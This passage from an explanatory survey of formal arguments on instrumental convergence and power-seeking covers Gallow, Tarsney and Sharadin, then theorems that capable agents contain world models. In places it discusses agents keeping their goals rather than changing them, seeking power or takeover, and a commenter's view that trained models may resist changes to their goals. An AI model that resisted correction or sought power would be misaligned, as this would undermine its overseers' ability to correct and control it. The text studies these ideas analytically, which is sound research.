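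In many decisions, Sia is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she can keep them and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will certainly make her choose *a*. By changing them she gets one particular world, and by keeping them she gets the better of two. If her desires for the three worlds follow the same distribution, she will keep them with probability 2/3. The arithmetic is the same as for the fork when the machine cares only about outcomes. Here, though, the result holds even though Sia may care about the change itself, because changing her desires removes one of her later choices. (The timing problem, by contrast, was about whether she would be irrational to let a goal go.)

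The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose that on each of ten days Sia can take that day's prize or wait for the next, and must take the tenth if she gets that far. If her desires for the ten prizes are independent and follow the same distribution, she has only a 1/10 chance of taking the first prize.

This tendency is strong, but it doesn't always favor survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing gives her more possible choices, so if she picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

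Gallow concludes that the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's fears of catastrophe. A "bias" here means only that an option is more likely than it would be if all options were equally likely. For example, people who pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but they are still unlikely to pick 500,000,000. A bias against leaving things to chance also doesn't mean that Sia would eliminate unpredictable humans, since a plan to do so might depend on how they reacted.

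### How similar worlds affect the result

A commenter on Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that complete plans are the wrong thing to compare. The commenter imagined a world described by a thousand numbers, which an agent can nudge slightly at each of a million steps. The agent can use its first step to improve its technology, which makes every later nudge ten times as large. Even if any two complete plans were equally likely to beat each other, nearly all the best plans might begin by improving technology.

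Gallow replied that two biases work in opposite directions in such cases. More plans may begin with a move that opens up further choices, but those plans may also be less predictable, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger. The commenter answered that the example could be made fully predictable, with the same number of moves available whether or not the technology improved, so that neither bias would apply.

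Whether the commenter is right depends on whether Sia's desires for different worlds are independent. If they are, improving technology gives no advantage, since as many histories begin with that move as with any other. If Sia instead values similar histories similarly, larger nudges let her reach more varied histories, and the best of a more varied set tends to be better. Another commenter made the related objection that worlds with shared features should not have independent values.

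In the fork, for example, the histories left-up and left-down differ only in the position of a dial that does nothing. If we draw their values independently, the best history lies on the right with probability 1/2. If the machine always values them equally, we are back to three options and the probability is 2/3. If it values them similarly but not identically, the probability will usually be in between. We have a reason to expect more convergence than Gallow finds if we think agents rarely care much about idle dials, but that is an assumption about what agents care about.

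### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney defines power without referring to rewards or particular environments. His agents face finite decision trees that end in one of at least three outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Each agent maximises expected utility, has a utility function that ranks only the final outcomes, and is certain that its utilities will stay the same.

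Tarsney's probability measure is less specific than Gallow's. It has to treat all relabellings of the outcomes alike and give every region of possible utility functions some probability. It also gives zero probability to utility functions on which every outcome is equally good, which excludes an agent that wants nothing. Tarsney doubts that this would be an agent. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

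If one path offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, an agent with a random utility function is more likely to take it, because the agent can never do worse there and may do better. Tarsney gets a stronger result when a path extends the agent's choices in every direction. For example, one path might give each of three outcomes a probability of exactly 1/3, while a second path lets the agent start from those probabilities and move up to ten percentage points from any outcome to any other. Every agent that prefers some outcome to another can gain by moving probability from the worse outcome to the better one, so it will always choose the second path and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

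This stronger result barely depends on the probability measure. It is a conditional claim about every expected utility maximiser that cares which outcome occurs, and it would hold even if we knew exactly what the agent wanted.

Tarsney thinks these results partly vindicate the claim that survival is useful for most goals. A dead agent has only one lottery, and if a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival never reduces its options. Free information doesn't reduce them either, because the agent can always ignore it. But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. At the fork, for example, going right means giving up the garden.

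If we relabel the garden as the library, the lotteries on the left become some of those available on the right, so a random agent is at least as likely to go right as left, though not always more likely. In one of Tarsney's examples, one path gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other leads to a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second path offers more lotteries, but both of them shift probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2. Agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 therefore take the first path, and agents with the opposite preference take the second. The two preferences are equally likely, so agents are equally likely to take either path.

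Sometimes no ranking of paths by power can predict which one an agent will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other path lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. The table shows the expected utility of each path for two kinds of agent.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome's probability |
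|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants a lower chance of the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a higher chance of the one good outcome. Relabelling the outcomes doesn't turn either agent into the other. What we know doesn't rule out either type, so we would need to know which is more common to predict the choice.

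This problem largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an expected utility maximiser. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, though an agent may still decline it if seeking it requires large sacrifices or the alternative is already good. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more informative about an AI that could take over the world than about an AI with many rivals, for which seeking power may be risky and mean giving up a quiet life.

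### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin considers agents that act on instrumental reasons, which are reasons to do whatever promotes their goals, and doesn't draw those goals at random. Sharadin asks what "promotes" means. Bostrom's language suggests that an action promotes a goal by making its achievement more likely, which raises the question of what baseline to compare against.

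Defining "promotes a goal" as "makes success more likely than if the agent did nothing" doesn't always work. Suppose Artie will get a job if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything at all. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin prefers to say that one action *rather than* another promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than the other would. On this definition, doing nothing rather than sending an email promotes Artie's goal of getting the job.

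Whether acquiring resources promotes a goal therefore depends on what the alternative is. Acquiring an enormous amount rather than nothing promotes almost any goal, but agents will rarely face that choice. Acquiring an enormous amount rather than a moderate amount would be more worrying, but many goals don't benefit from it. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner shop is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin also considers a rival account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better, and argues that this account doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either.

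The gum example works because the goal is modest and immediate. A goal with a longer horizon may leave more room to improve the odds of success. If someone wants there to be gum in her house every day for the next century, a million dollars would pay for spare supplies and a guard, and each might make success slightly more likely. An agent that cares only about the probability of success would have a reason to acquire more than a moderate amount of money. Sharadin can reply that this reason might be very weak, and that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. But without a probability measure over goals, the gum example can't show that most goals are different.

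### Does ignorance justify the measure?

If we know nothing about an agent's goals, it seems arbitrary to expect it to favour the library over the garden. This is the usual argument for treating all relabellings alike, but it doesn't settle which outcomes get labels. We could describe the fork as having three outcomes, or as having four if we count the garden with the dial up and the garden with the dial down separately. Treating all relabellings alike gives 2/3 with three outcomes and 1/2 with four. If we don't know what the machine wants, we can't tell which description to use, because that depends on whether the machine cares about the dial.

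Ignorance about goals is also different from knowledge of how common they are. Suppose we know that a die is heavily loaded towards one face, but not which. We should give a six a probability of 1/6 on the next roll, but we shouldn't expect about a sixth of the next thousand rolls to be sixes. Similarly, developers may build many AIs by much the same method and give them similar goals. Then, even if our ignorance leads us to give each AI a 2/3 probability of seeking power, nearly all of them might seek it, or hardly any, rather than about two in three.

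Bostrom's thesis also refers to a wide range of situations, and there is no agreed measure over those either. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face, so some of his results apply to particular decisions he describes.

Gallow defended his choice of measure by saying that he was interpreting the convergence thesis charitably, in light of the orthogonality thesis, and he asked critics which distribution they would prefer. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely. One commenter on Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary measure is the one produced by the training methods developers actually use. Gallow allows that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want some arbitrary other thing.

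Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random. His model leaves out agents that are intrinsically averse to seeking power, but he suggests that if we don't know an agent's basic preferences, we should think it as likely to be drawn to power as averse to it. That is reasonable for an agent we know nothing about, but less so for one whose developers have tried to make it averse to power. He also notes that for someone worried about catastrophe, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to justify concern.

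Training could also produce more concern for the future than choosing goals at random would. The commenter who traced instrumental convergence to caring about the future gave the example of Anthropic's language models. In the commenter's view, training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest implicitly gives it a preference to stay that way. The model would then have a reason to resist changes to its goals, even though nobody intended to give it one.

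## Theorems about every capable agent

Some general claims about agents start from what an agent can do and leave open what it wants. A guide who can take visitors to any spot they name in a marsh must know where the ground is firm, whether he loves the marsh or hates it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem by proving that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals has learned an accurate model of its environment. The theorem applies only to agents with this ability, so its scope depends on what the paper counts as a goal and how often the agent may fail.

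### What the agent must be able to do

The theorem's environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads to each possible next state with some probability, and these probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes dead ends such as the agent's destruction, which were central to the theorems about power.

The agent sees the current state in full and follows a fixed rule that picks an action based on what has happened so far and the goal it has been given. The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of acceptable states, or to take a certain action in one of them, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine in five steps, or else find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number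 of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so if raising the alarm is a single sub-goal, the robot's goal has a depth of five.

The permitted failure rate δ is relative to the best possible policy. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal with probability *M*, the agent must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)*M*. For example, if δ is 20% and the best possible policy would achieve a goal with probability 50%, the agent must achieve it with probability at least 40%. The agent must meet this bound for every goal up to some maximum depth *n*, although the proof uses only a small number of these goals.

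### Reading a model off the agent's choices

Suppose a delivery robot has to push a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. We want to learn this figure from the robot's choices, without looking inside the robot or counting how often the door opens. We tell the robot that it succeeds if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most *k* times in ten pushes, or if it presses a green button and the door then opens more than *k* times in ten pushes. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so the only decision that matters is which button to press.

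In ten pushes, the door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 65% chance of opening at most three times. The best choice is therefore green when *k* is 0, 1 or 2, and red from 3 upwards. If we raise *k* one step at a time and the robot switches to red at 3, we estimate the probability that a push opens the door as 3/10. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a complete model of the environment.

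A less capable robot may switch at the wrong point. With a permitted failure rate of 40%, it could choose red when *k* is 2, because red's 38% chance of success is just over 0.6 times green's 62%. Our estimate would then be 2/10. The permitted failure rate limits how far off the switch can be, and with more pushes, an error of one step changes the estimate less.

### What the error bound says

If *p* is the true probability and *p̂* the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

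|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each push adds two sub-goals, getting to the door to push it and then seeing the right result. The button adds one more, so a goal with ten pushes has depth 21. The table shows the largest possible error for the door.

| Permitted failure rate | 10 pushes (depth 21) | 100 pushes (depth 201) | 1,000 pushes (depth 2,001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.14 | 0.046 | 0.014 |
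| 40% | 0.19 | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.046 |

Multiplying the number of pushes by 100 divides the bound by 10. An agent with a tenth of the best possible chance of success needs ten times as many pushes as a perfect agent to get the same bound. For any failure rate below 100%, the bound becomes as small as we like if the agent can handle deep enough goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 would be about 0.003, three times the probability, so the agent might not have learned that the door ever opens.

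Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.171 for the least trained agents at the shallowest depth to 0.031 for the most trained at the greatest depth. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply, but the method still worked. However, these agents had learned explicit models and used them to plan, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model, but not whether agents trained without one acquire it anyway.

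The theorem proves that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. Similarly, a tide table contains information about the moon's orbit, but a harbour master can use the table without thinking about the moon. The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models*, could suggest that the agent consults its model, which the theorem doesn't prove.

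### Agents that are good only at the next step

At depth 1 the theorem gives no useful bound. This could have been a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate result about myopic agents, meaning agents reliable only at goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is perfect at these goals, we can't use its choices to bound the environment's probabilities.

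A myopic agent, which tries to do well only at the next step, needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. A robot choosing between two doors should push the left one if it opens more often, whether the doors open 30% and 20% of the time or 90% and 80%. The proof uses the extreme case in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, so the robot's choice is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. A myopic agent might still have an excellent model, but it doesn't need one to choose well.

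Earlier, "myopic" described a machine that cared only about the immediate result of its action, but here it describes a limit on ability. The theorem doesn't cover a person who cares deeply about the next century but is hopeless at any plan with more than one step.

### From caring to competence

The theorem doesn't require the agent to have its own goals, a utility function or consistent preferences. Someone else supplies the goals, and the agent may want nothing between requests. Goals can include actions as well as states, so the theorem isn't restricted to agents that pursue end results.

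But the goals in the proof are about later events, such as how often a door will open in the next hundred pushes. The argument from unknown goals assumed that an agent cares about its future. This theorem instead assumes that the agent can reliably bring about a future that somebody else has specified.

Some assumption about motivation remains too, because the failure rate measures what the agent does when it is given a goal. A robot that ignores every request has a failure rate of 100%, however well it understands doors. The man who won't break a promise will fail at any goal that requires him to break one. The theorem therefore covers agents that are able and willing to pursue the goals in the test.

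Its conclusion also covers only what the agent has learned. An agent with a perfect model of its environment might have no interest in surviving or gathering resources, so the theorem doesn't support DL's conclusion that every intelligent agent would seek power.

In the earlier theorems, the researcher tells the agent its task and can compare its responses across different tasks or environments. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the explicit task label, so the agent has only its own past experience to go on. Any model it has must then be in its memory, and the question becomes what that memory must contain.

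### Chance, hidden states and uneven skill

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random and can see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions. The theorem still holds for agents that randomise, but the new proof requires a failure rate below 50%. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between red and green would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

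More surprisingly, we can recover the probabilities from the agent's choices even if the states are hidden and all look the same to it. This works because the goals are about the real states, whether or not the agent can recognise them. If the robot wanders at random for long enough, it will eventually push the door the required number of times without knowing it. Only its choice of button requires knowledge, because to choose well it must know how likely the door is to open.

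Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals are about what the agent observes. If everything always looks the same, an agent can achieve such goals perfectly and know nothing about the world behind its observations. The result therefore doesn't cover an agent whose abilities extend only to its own sensory input, much as AIXI-tl's goals extend only to its input. The result may also fail if the agent has to succeed quickly, because wandering at random would no longer be the best policy.

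Another difficulty is that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent is less than optimal and responds only to its goal and the current state, it will exceed any fixed failure rate below 100% at some depth. Small shortfalls can add up. An agent with 99% of the best possible chance at each independent sub-goal has about 37% of the best chance of completing a hundred of them, and less than 1% for five hundred. So although the error bound shrinks towards zero as depth increases, agents of this kind eventually stop meeting its condition.

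Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. A robot could then pass the test for the door and fail the test for the lift. Their procedure takes the transition's true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it, so it suits auditing an agent in a known environment better than learning about an unknown environment.

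Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of test goals, so the guarantee is weaker. However deep the goals are, the bound on the average error never falls below the average shortfall in performance, because an agent can do well on average while knowing very little about a few transitions. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep track of distinctions the goals never test, so the robot need not know the colour of the door if no goal depends on it.

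### The good regulator theorem

The idea that controlling something requires a model of it is much older. A regulator is something that keeps a result steady despite disturbances. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims that a regulator that works as well as possible and is no more complicated than necessary is isomorphic to what it regulates, meaning roughly that their structures match.

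A heating controller reads the weather outside and keeps a room at a constant temperature. If it uses the high setting in cold weather, the low setting in mild weather and no heating in hot weather, its settings correspond to the weather. In the theorem, such a correspondence is enough to count as a model.

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) says that the theorem's original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematics paper. The title says that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Making a model usually means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from some information about them. Wentworth considers the claim simply false in that sense of "model", according to a passage quoted in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

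Richens and colleagues make a similar criticism. They read the theorem as showing only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Such a policy can choose the same action in every state. If a building is so well insulated that the room stays at the right temperature without heating, the best controller leaves the heating off in all weather. That controller would count as a model of the weather even though nothing about it varies with the weather.

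The simplicity condition also excludes some good regulators. Suppose two settings work equally well on mild days and the controller tosses a coin to choose between them. It regulates the room perfectly, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it is more complicated than necessary. The slogan about every good regulator is therefore too broad, even in this thin sense of "model".

The newer theorem adds a large set of goals. An agent that always presses the green button does well when *k* is low and fails when *k* is high, so a constant policy can't pass the test.

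Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, start from the many artificial systems that perform tasks with apparently no model. They prove a different result, about how an observer can interpret any agent able to perform a regulation task. Like Dennett's intentional stance, the result covers many systems, partly because it is about how someone can describe an agent and doesn't require identifying a separate part of the agent that does the modelling.

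### Scoring every agent by reward

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter do the opposite in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a formal measure of machine intelligence. Their agent can be anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. Its score is the reward it can expect in each computable environment, added up with greater weight for simpler environments:

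Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent with policy π can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. An environment with a 10-bit program gets eight times the weight of one with a 13-bit program.

This is a definition, not a theorem, so it doesn't imply that a high-scoring agent must contain a model or anything else in particular. It is also hard to use as a test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that the score is only asymptotically computable, which means a program can approach the true value but can't be relied on to finish calculating it.

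This measure needs a way of weighting environments, just as claims about "most goals" needed a way of weighting goals. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this justification. The objection seems fair if we want to know how an agent will perform in the environments it will face, which may not be the simplest ones.

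The measure also assumes that agents care about reward. An agent that is superb at making paperclips in every environment but ignores reward still gets a score, but a low one, except where paperclips happen to bring reward. By Bostrom's definition this agent is highly intelligent, because it predicts and plans well, but Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't distinguish its indifference to reward from a lack of ability. Similarly, an agent that seeks only immediate reward can score low in environments where the largest rewards come late, even if it is capable of getting them.

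### What selection would favour

Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposes a research programme to derive an agent's structure from the process that produced it. A selection theorem would show what kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, machine learning or market competition favours in a broad class of environments. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives two non-biological examples of selection, a researcher who scraps some designs and keeps others, and traders who thrive or go bankrupt.

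The programme treats what an agent can care about as an open question. Wentworth asks what kind of thing a goal is and what a utility function takes as input. Coherence theorems use the outcomes of bets, while AI researchers often use states of the world or whole trajectories. Human goals seem to be about variables in people's own models of the world that nobody observes directly, such as whether a friend is happy. A selection theorem might show which kind of goal a given process tends to produce, so we would not have to assume one at the start.

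Few results cover every capable agent. Wentworth acknowledges in *Selection Theorems* that coherence theorems don't directly address selection. They show that an incoherent agent could use a better strategy, and we then expect selection to favour that strategy, all else being equal. But if avoiding a small loss takes a great deal of extra computation, a selection process that also rewards speed may favour the agent that accepts the loss.

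Nayebi describes the 2026 results as selection theorems. They show that good performance requires predictive structure, and they also link other structures to other sets of tasks. Tasks that fall into separate blocks favour separate modules, and tasks whose conditions change favour an internal variable that tracks the current conditions. These results leave a similar gap, because they show what an agent must contain if it performs well enough, but not whether a particular training process will produce an agent that does.

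*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* considers the related problem of whether a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states must contain a model of the world and a process that searches for plans. An earlier statement of the condition left out "robustly", so it also covered black holes, which pull distant matter into a small region without modelling anything. The condition doesn't mention caring, but influencing distant things takes time, so it too requires an ability to affect the future.

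Selection theorems cover only agents that such a process produced. An engineer could build Shah's twitching robot by hand, even if natural selection or the market would have eliminated it. Even when there is selection, the outcome depends on the selection criterion. If a developer keeps whichever program gets the best result at the next step, the myopic exception applies, and the winning program may have no model of its environment.
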